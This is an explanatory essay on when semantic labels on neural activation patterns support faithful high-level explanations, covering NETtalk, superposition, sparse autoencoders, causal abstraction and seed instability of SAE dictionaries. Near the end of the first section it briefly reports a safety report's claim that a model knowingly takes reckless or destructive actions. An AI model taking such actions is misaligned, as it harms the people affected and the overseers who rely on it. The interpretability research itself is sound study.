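# When Semantic Labels on Neural Activation Patterns Support Faithful High-Level Explanations

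## Networks, activation patterns and levels of description

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many simple units joined by adjustable connections. Training sets the strength of the connections, and nobody specifies what the intermediate numbers stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks work internally. Researchers in this field attach semantic labels, which are human-readable statements such as "this pattern stands for a vowel", to patterns of internal activity. They then explain the network in terms of these labels, which gives a high-level description. The description is faithful if it correctly describes how the network produces its output, and is not merely plausible or correlated with that output.

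### Nodes, weights and update rules

Each unit in a network, or node, holds one number, its activation. Nodes are usually arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and any layers between them are called hidden layers. Every connection between nodes has a weight, a number that training adjusts. To compute a node's activation, the program multiplies each incoming value by the weight on its connection, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. This calculation is the node's update rule. A common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

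A network with two hidden nodes is enough to control a staircase lamp from two switches. Let x₁ be 1 when the downstairs switch is up and 0 when it is down, and let x₂ do the same for the upstairs switch. Call the hidden nodes A and B:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Lamp = A − 2B

With both switches up, A is ReLU(2) = 2 and B is ReLU(1) = 1, so the lamp's value is 2 − 2 = 0 and it stays dark. With only one switch up, A is 1 and B is 0, and the lamp is lit.

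| Downstairs | Upstairs | A | B | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An activation vector is the list of activations of a group of nodes. With both switches up, the activation vector of the hidden layer is (2, 1). Each activation vector is a point in a space with one axis for each node. An activation pattern is either the activation vector for a given input or a direction, subspace or region in this space.

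A and B are easy to label in this example. A counts the switches that are up, and B is active only when both are up. In a network that has learned its own weights, someone has to investigate what the units do before labeling them.

### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, did this for a network called NETtalk. Its input was a window of seven characters. Each character had 29 input nodes, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These fed 80 hidden nodes, which fed 26 output nodes. The network output the phoneme, or elementary speech sound, of the middle letter, using the letters on either side as context. Twenty-one of the output nodes stood for features of articulation such as "voiced" or "nasal", and the other five for stress and syllable boundaries. The update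 rule was a weighted sum E followed by a smooth curve, 1/(1 + e^−E), instead of a ReLU.

Training started from small random weights. After each word, back-propagation adjusted the network's 18,629 weights to shrink the gap between its output and the correct pronunciation. A version with 120 hidden nodes got 98% of phonemes right on the 1,000 common words in its training set, and 77% on a dictionary of 20,012 words before any further training. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that the weights of the 80-node version held about 80,000 bits of information, against nearly 2,000,000 for the dictionary, so the network could not have stored the dictionary word by word. It must have contained some of the regularities of English spelling, although nobody had written pronunciation rules into it.

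To find them, Sejnowski and Rosenberg examined the 80-node hidden layer of a trained network. About a fifth of the hidden nodes were highly active on any given input. A few were easy to interpret, such as one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity, so the researchers turned to patterns across the whole layer. For each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences in the training words, such as the letter c pronounced as /k/, they averaged the activity of every hidden node. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers. A clustering procedure then grouped vectors that were close together and combined those groups into larger ones, forming a tree.

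The main division in the tree separated vowels from consonants completely. The vowels then divided by letter, while the consonants clustered more by similar sound. Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) add in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* that /p/ and /b/ lay very close together. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The same hierarchy appeared in all three, with some differences in detail, even though their final weights were completely different and no node in one network could be matched with a node of the same function in another.

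This is good evidence that the labels "vowel" and "consonant" fit a stable pattern rather than an accident of one training run, but weaker evidence about how the network pronounces a word. The clustering used averages over categories that the researchers had chosen beforehand. Their output code also gave vowels a set of nodes for tongue height that hardly any consonant uses, so we would expect some separation in the layer that feeds those nodes.

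### From nodes to directions

A code is local when one node stands for one thing, and distributed when a pattern across several nodes stands for each thing and each node takes part in several patterns. Churchland and Sejnowski place NETtalk's hidden layer between these extremes, since each node takes part in several letter-to-sound correspondences but not in all of them. They also point out that whether a layer counts as local or distributed depends on what is being labelled. NETtalk's input layer is local with respect to letters but distributed with respect to words, and its output layer is local with respect to features of articulation but distributed with respect to phonemes.

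For some time, single nodes remained the natural things to label. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts how early work on image classifiers suggested that individual nodes encoded attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge". This match became doubtful in larger and more complex networks. Many nodes respond to several unrelated things, and a label that lists them all is of little use in an explanation.

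Researchers usually label directions in activation space instead of single nodes. The strength of a direction in an activation vector is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. In the lamp network, neither hidden node is active in all and only the cases where the switches differ. For the direction (1, −2), the sum is A − 2B, which is 1 when the switches differ and 0 otherwise. The label "the switches differ" therefore fits that direction better than it fits either node.

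Directions may also explain why nodes respond to unrelated things. In a space with n axes, at most n directions can be at right angles to one another, and a network may need to represent far more properties than it has nodes. Williams and colleagues describe the hypothesis, which many researchers now hold, that networks encode features "in superposition", along directions that are almost at right angles and span many nodes.

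Two nodes can give a crude picture of how this might work. Suppose that their values can be negative, as they can before a ReLU, and that the network has to register whether a text is French, whether it is verse and whether it is sarcastic. These properties can be assigned three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for verse and (−0.5, −0.87) for sarcasm. A plain French text gives the vector (1, 0). The readings along the three directions are then 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU on each reading sets the two negative ones to zero. French verse gives the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), so "French" and "verse" each read 0.5 when they should read 1. The scheme works well when few properties are present at once, but the readings become less accurate as more are added. With more nodes, the directions can be much closer to right angles, which reduces this interference.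 All three properties change the value of the first node, so a label naming only one of them would not accurately describe that node.

Williams and colleagues note that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers distinguish these as the vehicle of a representation and its content. A direction is a vehicle, and a semantic label is a claim about its content, so researchers can correctly identify which directions matter to a network and still mislabel what they represent.

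### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie in superposition, researchers need a way to find their directions. A widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the network under study. Researchers record the activation vector x at one place in the studied network for a very large number of inputs. The SAE then learns to rebuild x in two steps.

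The encoder computes f = ReLU(Wx + b). The list f is longer than x, often many times longer, and each entry corresponds to one element of a learned dictionary. The decoder computes x̂ = Df + c. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in the original activation space, so x̂ is a sum of dictionary directions, weighted by the entries of f, plus the constant c.

Training minimises a combination of two terms, in the simplest version ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term is the error in the copy. The second grows with the total activity in f and pushes most entries to zero on any one input, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. λ sets the trade-off between the two. In the two-node example, a successful SAE would have a dictionary of three elements and rewrite (1, 0) as one unit of "French" and none of the other two.

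Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or another model examines the inputs that strongly activate a dictionary element and describes what those inputs have in common, much as Sejnowski and Rosenberg labelled a branch of their tree "vowel". The candidates for labelling that the method produces depend partly on choices such as the size of the dictionary.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level describes what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level describes the steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. At the computational level, the lamp network lights the lamp when the switches differ. Its algorithm is to count the switches that are up and subtract two if both are. Another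 network could have hidden nodes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), labelled "only downstairs is up" and "only upstairs is up", and add their values. Both networks light the lamp for the same switch settings but use different steps, so one cannot tell from behaviour alone which algorithm a network uses. High-level descriptions of neural networks are mostly claims at the algorithmic level.

Marr held that one could study each level independently of those beneath it. Churchland and Sejnowski reject this, and they doubt that there are only three levels. A brain has structure at the scale of membranes, cells, circuits and whole systems, and at every scale one can ask how a part contributes to what the other parts do. Williams and colleagues argue similarly that mechanisms in artificial networks contain other mechanisms, and that no single level has a unique claim to be the mechanistic one. On this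 view, descriptions of NETtalk in terms of vowels and in terms of weights can both be true, but we still need to explain how they fit together.

### What labels and update rules leave open

Once the weights and the input are fixed, the update rules determine every activation in the network, but not what any activation means. Suppose an electrician wires the lamp network so that 1 stands for a switch that is down. Every row of the table stays the same, but activity in B now means that both switches are down.

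Someone who labels a pattern may know what it responds to without knowing what it leads to. Churchland and Sejnowski illustrate this with a network that Lehky and Sejnowski had trained to work out the curvature of a surface from the shading in an image. After training, its hidden nodes responded best to bars and edges of light at particular angles, like certain cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Anyone who recorded only those responses would probably label the nodes as detectors of object boundaries, as researchers had customarily labeled the cells. But the nodes extracted curvature, and this function could be identified only from their outgoing connections, which Lehky and Sejnowski call the projective field. The example shows that an inference from responses to function can fail even when the responses are recorded accurately, though it does not show that the cells in the cortex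 compute curvature.

Labels and update rules together are still not always enough for a high-level explanation. Suppose we know all the weights in the lamp network and label node A "at least one switch is up" whenever it is active. This label is true on every input, but no rule stated in terms of it can give the state of the lamp, because the lamp is lit when one switch is up and dark when two are. If we instead label A "the number of switches that are up", we can state the rule that the lamp is lit when the number is one.

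There are two questions to answer. First, when do a network's update rules and a set of labels on its activation patterns together fix a set of rules, exact or approximate, by which the labelled quantities determine one another and the output? Second, when do the rules for the labelled quantities correctly describe what the network does?

Developers already use such descriptions to assess the safety of their models. In February 2026, Anthropic experimented with SAE features as "practical tools for investigating model behavior" in its alignment assessment of its language model Claude Opus 4.6. In the June 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used interpretability analyses as the basis for the high-level claim that Mythos 5 "is aware" that some of its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive when it takes them.

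## State the high-level description as a claim that can fail

Suppose a researcher studies a network that compares pairs of objects, and reports that "the model checks whether the pairs match". It is hard to know what would count against this claim, because the researcher has not specified which objects form a pair, what the network does with the result, or whether it makes this check on every input.

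The researcher can make the statement testable by writing it as a causal model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, the possible values of each variable, and a mechanism for each variable. A mechanism is a function that computes a variable's value from the values of other variables, called its parents. Update rules have the same form, but the variables in a high-level description are the labelled quantities instead of node activations. The researcher should also state the inputs on which they expect the model to hold.

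### The hierarchical equality task

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. The psychologist David Premack introduced a well-known version in 1983, and researchers have since used the task to test whether infants and animals can recognise a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons have not.

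The obvious way to solve the task is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard write this algorithm as a causal model with seven variables, each of which is 0 or 1:

A1, A2, A3 and A4 are the four objects.

B1 = 1 if A1 = A2, and 0 otherwise.

B2 = 1 if A3 = A4, and 0 otherwise.

C = 1 ("yes") if B1 = B2, and 0 ("no") otherwise.

There are 16 possible inputs, and each row of this truth table covers four of them:

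| A1, A2 | A3, A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 or 11 | 00 or 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 or 11 | 01 or 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 00 or 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 or 10 | 01 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three mechanisms are the same function, so *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) trains a network to compare two objects and then applies it three times.

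The objects' possible values affect which methods give the right answers. When every object is 0 or 1, C is 1 exactly when an even number of the inputs are 1, so a network could get all 16 answers right by counting the 1s, without comparing any pair. It could also compare A1 with A3 and A2 with A4. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use three shapes (a triangle, a square and a pentagon), which gives 81 possible inputs. If the input is triangle, triangle, square, pentagon, only the first pair matches, so the answer should be "no". A network that compared the first shape with the third and the second with the fourth would find two mismatches and answer "yes".

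Adding more shapes does not rule out every alternative. A network might compute B1 and then work out the answer from B1, A3 and A4 without computing B2. Or it might carry A1 forward unchanged and make all the comparisons in the last step. Both alternatives give the right answer on every input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) requires this of any algorithm for a task. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) treats these alternatives as separate hypotheses about a single trained network.

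These hypotheses make different predictions about interventions. Intervening on a variable in a causal model means overriding its mechanism and holding it at a chosen value while the other mechanisms work as usual. If the input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, then B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. If we hold B1 at 0, C becomes 1, even though the first two shapes still match. This combination never occurs in normal operation, so the truth table doesn't cover it. If the network carries out the algorithm, one activation pattern should play the role of B1 and another the role of B2, and changing them should have the predicted effects.

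### Four claims about a pattern

A researcher who labels a pattern "the first pair matches" could be making any of four claims, each stronger than the last:

1. The pattern carries this information.
2. The network uses the information.
3. The network carries out the algorithm above.
4. The algorithm predicts what the network will do on new inputs.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should match interpretability claims to their evidence. It uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which runs from associations to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

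An association is enough to show that a pattern carries information. The researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to predict whether the first pair matches, and then test it on inputs it wasn't trained on. The probe also needs a control, because high accuracy may partly reflect the probe's ability to memorise. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and Liang showing that probes can learn to predict even randomly assigned labels.

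Showing that the network uses the information requires an intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the same task in which a variable D1 compares the first pair, D2 computes the answer from all four inputs, and C copies D2. A probe could read from D1, with perfect accuracy, whether the first pair matches, but changing D1 would never change the answer. Something similar can happen in real networks. Joshi and colleagues report that Elazar and others found no correlation between how accurately a probe can extract a property and how important that property is for the model's task.

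The third claim requires more evidence than an intervention that changes the output. If strengthening the pattern simply made "yes" more likely, the pattern would affect the answer without serving as B1, because setting B1 to 1 should give "yes" only if the second pair matches. Under the algorithm, flipping B1 or B2 alone should also reverse the answer, while flipping both should leave it unchanged. Researchers can test these predictions with interchange interventions, which replace activity on one input with activity from another.

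Joshi and colleagues make a related point about language models that refuse harmful requests. If activations in a layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can also conclude that the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. But this doesn't show that they are *the* mechanism of refusal, since other parts of the model might have the same effect.

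They also argue that a claim about what would have happened on a particular input requires a model of what stays fixed, in addition to an intervention. This seems too demanding for claims about the activations of a deterministic network, since we know the weights and update rules and can rerun the network on the same input with one activation changed. The problem is more serious for claims about labels. Many activation vectors could satisfy "if the first pair had not matched", so we don't know which one to substitute for the actual vector.

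For the fourth claim, the researcher needs either tests on new kinds of input or a good reason to expect the algorithm to carry over to them. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who solves the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If she is using the algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, whatever plays the part of B2 in her mind represents sameness only within some limited domain, at best. She must be able to tell the arrows apart because the algorithm gives the answer only once each new object has the right value of A3 or A4.

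Evidence is mixed on whether descriptions of language models generalise. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study in which Huang and colleagues located causal variables inside models and used them to predict behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira. But Joshi and colleagues cite findings that probes can fail when the distribution of inputs changes, and that edits to a model can stop working when the prompt is paraphrased.

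In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. For 53.5% of the 185 claims with valid scores, the wording could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supports. We should treat this figure with caution, because seven language models that repeated the classification reached an agreement score of only 0.56 on the size of these gaps between wording and method, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The coding scheme also counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though researchers often use the word informally to mean "can be decoded from". Excluding gaps that depended only on such conventional wording reduced the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured the claims' wording, and that the result does not show the underlying findings to be unreliable.

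### Faithfulness, plausibility and matching outputs

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a faithful interpretation, which reflects the model's actual reasoning, from a plausible one, which people find convincing. They warn that confusing the two can be dangerous. For example, a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend might believe a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it.

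Asking people to rate explanations does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the explanations look more sensible when the answer is right, but the highlighted text would be unrelated to the model's reasoning. Similarly, most people would solve the equality task by comparing the two pairs, which makes that algorithm a plausible description of a network but is not evidence that the description is faithful.

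Matching the network's outputs is not enough for faithfulness either. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, some evaluation methods assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two lamp networks in the previous section are a counterexample, since they always give the same output but take different steps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues similarly criticise LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model to the network's outputs on similar inputs. LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks with identical behaviour, whatever happens inside them.

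*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness over a given distribution of inputs to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own. This definition needs two adjustments for high-level descriptions. B1 is 0 or 1 while the network's state is a vector of many numbers, so we need a label map from activation vectors to values of B1 to compare them. We also have to allow one step of the algorithm to span several layers of the network.

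Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation that is simpler than the model loses information, so they expect it to differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They suggest assessing how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or regions of the input space. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm on 80 of the 81 inputs but wrongly answers "no" when given four pentagons. The description then predicts the network's output on those 80 inputs, and it is exactly right if we restrict it to triangles and squares.

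Any overall score depends on the researcher's choices. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues list three: how to measure the similarity between the network's states and those of the high-level model, which interventions to test and how often, and how to combine the results. A high average could hide failures on rare but important inputs, and they suggest that some domains may require perfect faithfulness for safety reasons. If researchers settle these choices, and the score that would refute the description, before running the test, they may be less tempted to adjust the claim afterwards. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open validation problem, because existing tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

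### Explanation as a guide to what would change

Geiger, Harding and Icard treat a causal model as an explanation by drawing on an interventionist account associated with the philosopher James Woodward. On this account, an explanation identifies what made a difference to the outcome. A good one tells us what would have happened under different conditions and gives us some ability to control the outcome, at least in principle. The equality algorithm explains why a network answers "no" to triangle, triangle, square, pentagon by showing that the network would have answered "yes" if the last two shapes had matched, or if B2 had been 1 for some other reason. The weights and update rules also determine what would have happened, but in a form that people cannot easily follow.

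This account also helps us decide how specific a label should be. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Similarly, "the first two shapes are both triangles" would be a poor label for B1 = 1, because two squares would have had the same effect.

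Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Piccinini, and Rusanen and Lappi, as philosophers who deny that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. One reason to doubt that it is causal is that an explanation at Marr's computational level should also show why a system's strategy suits its problem. For example, when there are only two kinds of object, counting the 1s always gives the same answer as comparing the pairs. This is a fact of arithmetic, and no intervention on a network could change it. A full explanation of why a network succeeds at the task may well include such facts, because they show that any system following the algorithm will give the right answers. But showing that a particular network follows that algorithm rather than one of its rivals still requires evidence about causes inside the network.

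## Choose which activation patterns to label

The equality algorithm has a variable B1, but the algorithm doesn't determine where in a network to look for it. The researcher has to choose whether to label a single node, a direction, a larger subspace, an element of an SAE dictionary, a region of activation space, or a part of the weights. A poor choice can hide a true description. For example, someone who considered only single nodes in the lamp network would miss "the switches differ".

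### The candidates

The argument for labeling single nodes is that update rules such as ReLU act on each node separately. The network therefore treats the axes of activation space differently from other directions, which can lead training to align features with nodes. This sometimes happens, but many nodes in large networks respond to several unrelated things.

There is a similar argument for labelling directions. Every node in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of activations, and a weighted sum measures the strength of one direction, so the network can compute that strength in a single step. But a direction gives only one number. Suppose a network encodes the time on a twelve-hour clock as a point on a circle, with twelve o'clock at (0, 1), three at (1, 0) and six at (0, −1). The first coordinate is 0 at both twelve and six, and every other direction in the plane also gives the same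 value at two different times. The label "the time" therefore fits the whole plane better than any direction in it.

Joshi and colleagues allow for such cases by defining a feature as a subspace of any dimension, whether or not people can interpret it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites work by Fel and colleagues on methods that learn groups of directions together. The visual concepts these methods recovered typically had two to four dimensions.

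A region is a more flexible unit, since it can have boundaries. Suppose the lamp's two switches are dimmers, so x₁ and x₂ can take any value from 0 to 1. When x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, node B is inactive and the lamp's value is x₁ + x₂. Above 1, B is active and the value is 2 − x₁ − x₂. ReLU divides the space into flat-sided regions, or polytopes, and within each one the network follows a single linear rule. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes interpreting networks through these regions. It clusters activations because a small region may have a single meaning even where a whole direction does not.

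The number of regions is a serious difficulty. A layer of 80 ReLU nodes has 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) combinations of active and inactive nodes, although many may never occur. The blog post *On polytopes* calls a full enumeration intractable and criticises a published method because its running time grows in proportion to the number of regions. It is also unclear how to describe what many regions have in common, such as that all the pictures in them show a sunny day.

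Philosophers were debating the choice of units well before SAEs existed. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that anyone who attributes content to a neural network should state what type of thing carries it. He proposes clusters of nearby activation vectors. The vowel vectors in NETtalk's hidden layer roughly form such a cluster. Clusters could help explain how a network handles new inputs, because later layers tend to process a new vector inside a cluster in the same way as the training examples already there. Azhar (2016) proposed polytopes as the carriers of content. Williams and colleagues list both philosophers, along with Clark (1993), as forerunners of the current debate about directions.

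All these units are patterns of activity, but parameter decomposition divides up the weights. Researchers look for a way to write the weights as a sum of components so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. The lamp network's weights split into one component that runs through A and another that runs through B. Deleting the component through B changes nothing when one switch is up, but raises the lamp's value from 0 to 2 when both are up. A good label for this component would be "cancels the light when both switches are up", which names an operation rather than a quantity. Weight components could therefore serve as the rules of a high-level description, and activation patterns as its variables. But there are infinitely many ways to write a set of weights as a sum, so researchers still need a reason to prefer one.

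### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

SAE dictionary elements are also directions, but the training procedure selects them, so the researcher does not have to guess. If a network had one correct list of features and SAEs could find it, every training run should produce the same list.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 elements each on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired each element of one dictionary with an element of the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, measured by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). They counted an element as shared if it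 had the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7, for both the encoder and the decoder.

Only 42% of the elements were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 elements on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the elements in an SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched elements were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its counterpart in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second SAE might never have thought to look for the first label.

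In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 elements. For each element of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that element's own. On average, an element reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. They called an element stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

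These SAEs used the TopK method, which keeps only the k largest entries of f and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising total activity. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried other types, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each element:

| SAE type | Active elements | Variance reproduced | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
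| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The type with the most repeatable dictionary reconstructed the activations least accurately. Longer training reduced TopK's unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who studied different models and also required the encoder directions to match.

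One possible reason for the disagreement is that an SAE can cover a plane, like the clock's, with many different sets of directions, and the random seed may determine which set it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data built from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the directions were spread across the space and the other twenty lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost every time, but elements for the twenty reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

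In GPT-2, the unstable elements from one seed spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another seed. This fits the explanation, but the unstable elements were spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions (compared with 80% for stable ones), far more than a single plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

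### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary may replace one general element with several more specific ones, a change researchers call feature splitting. For example, an element for legal text might split into elements for contracts, statutes and court judgments. Williams and colleagues argue this is a problem only if we assume a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe an SAE dictionary as a useful way to divide activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model really uses.

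This answers the worry about splitting as long as the general element and the specific ones are consistent on the same text, but under absorption they are not. In an example that Paulo and Belrose take from Chanin and colleagues, a dictionary has one element for "starts with the letter L" and another for the word "lion". The general element may stay inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

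The SAE's training objective can produce this result. Suppose the network represents "lion" as the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for the initial L and one for everything else about the word. A dictionary with one element for each direction reconstructs this vector by activating both at 1, for a total activity of 2. If the "lion" element instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector alone with an activity of √2 (about 1.41), which reduces the penalty on total activity. But a researcher who relied on the "starts with L" element would wrongly conclude that the network did not represent the first letter of "lion".

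Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their SAEs, but they caution that researchers had mostly used the available test on a different part of the network, and that it may not work well on the part they studied.

### Statistics of the activations or parts of the computation

An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct activations without information about how later layers use them. If two properties usually occur together in the training text, the SAE may give them a single dictionary element even if the network uses them separately. Critics can therefore object that the dictionary describes the statistics of the activations and may not pick out the parts the network computes with.

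Experiments on networks with random weights support this objection. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of them with randomised weights. A language model labelled 100 elements sampled from each SAE, then used each label to judge which words activated the element.

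For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's usual input vector in the trained model with fresh random noise, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that much of the structure behind the good scores came from the text. A random network gives the word "lion" a consistent starting vector, and an SAE can detect that consistency even if the network has learned nothing.

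In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in the random models features at every depth tended to respond to only one or a few words. The gap in scores was also wider for the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess games in which SAEs extracted much better structure from trained networks than from random ones. The result counts against using high label scores as evidence of learned computation, but it does not show that SAEs fail to find any.

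Heap and colleagues also suggest that a random network performs a simple computation, since it preserves structure in its input, and that the SAE may describe this computation faithfully. That would defend the SAE's accuracy, but it would not help a researcher explain what the network has learned.

Another reply is to test whether the same features reappear when SAEs are trained with different seeds. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, the share of the dictionary that was stable across seeds fell sharply, although the labels could still score well. Comparing seeds can therefore expose a problem that label scores miss. But a regularity in the activations could reappear in every dictionary even if the network doesn't use it, so stability does not settle the objection.

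Gerasimov and colleagues also deleted elements from the SAE's copy of the activations before passing it to the rest of GPT-2. They deleted four times as many unstable elements as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active. Deleting stable elements still harmed the model's next-word predictions much more, so later layers evidently depend on the information these elements carry. However, stable elements also account for most of the variance in the activations, and we would expect removing that much variance to harm the predictions no matter how it was divided into elements.

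Researchers can also change what the SAE learns to preserve. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains SAEs to preserve the network's output when their copy replaces the original activations, instead of only matching the activations. It reports that training was robust to the choice of seed, although it compared only two seeds. Training SAEs to preserve the output meets the objection more directly because the later layers influence the dictionary. But the copy can preserve the output as a whole even if some dictionary elements have no separate role in the computation. Only interventions on particular elements can establish that they have separate roles.

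### Labelling blocks of coordinates

A researcher may not need a unique dictionary if the alternatives all support the same high-level description. Joshi and colleagues express this idea in terms of identifiability. More than one description often fits the evidence equally well, and researchers can make claims about whatever those descriptions have in common. Zaghw and colleagues prove a theorem about what the descriptions have in common when researchers label whole blocks of coordinates.

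Let x be the coordinates of a learned representation, such as the entries of f in an SAE, divided into blocks x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴮ⁾. Each high-level variable Z_b gets its value from one block through a label map π_b, so Z_b = π_b(x⁽ᵇ⁾). The high-level model is a constructive causal abstraction of the representation if intervening to set whole blocks to new values, then applying the label maps, gives the same result as setting the corresponding variables to the labels of those values in the high-level model.

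Now let T be any invertible recoding, which replaces x with y = T(x). To carry out an old intervention in the new coordinates, we undo T, intervene, and apply T again. Zaghw and colleagues ask when two things remain true for every constructive abstraction built on the original blocks: that each high-level variable still depends on its own separate group of coordinates, and that intervening on the variable still means setting its group to fixed values. They prove that this is guaranteed exactly when

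T = σ ∘ D,

where D recodes each block separately and invertibly, and σ then rearranges the coordinates. The label maps have to change along with the coordinates. Any other recoding breaks at least one abstraction.

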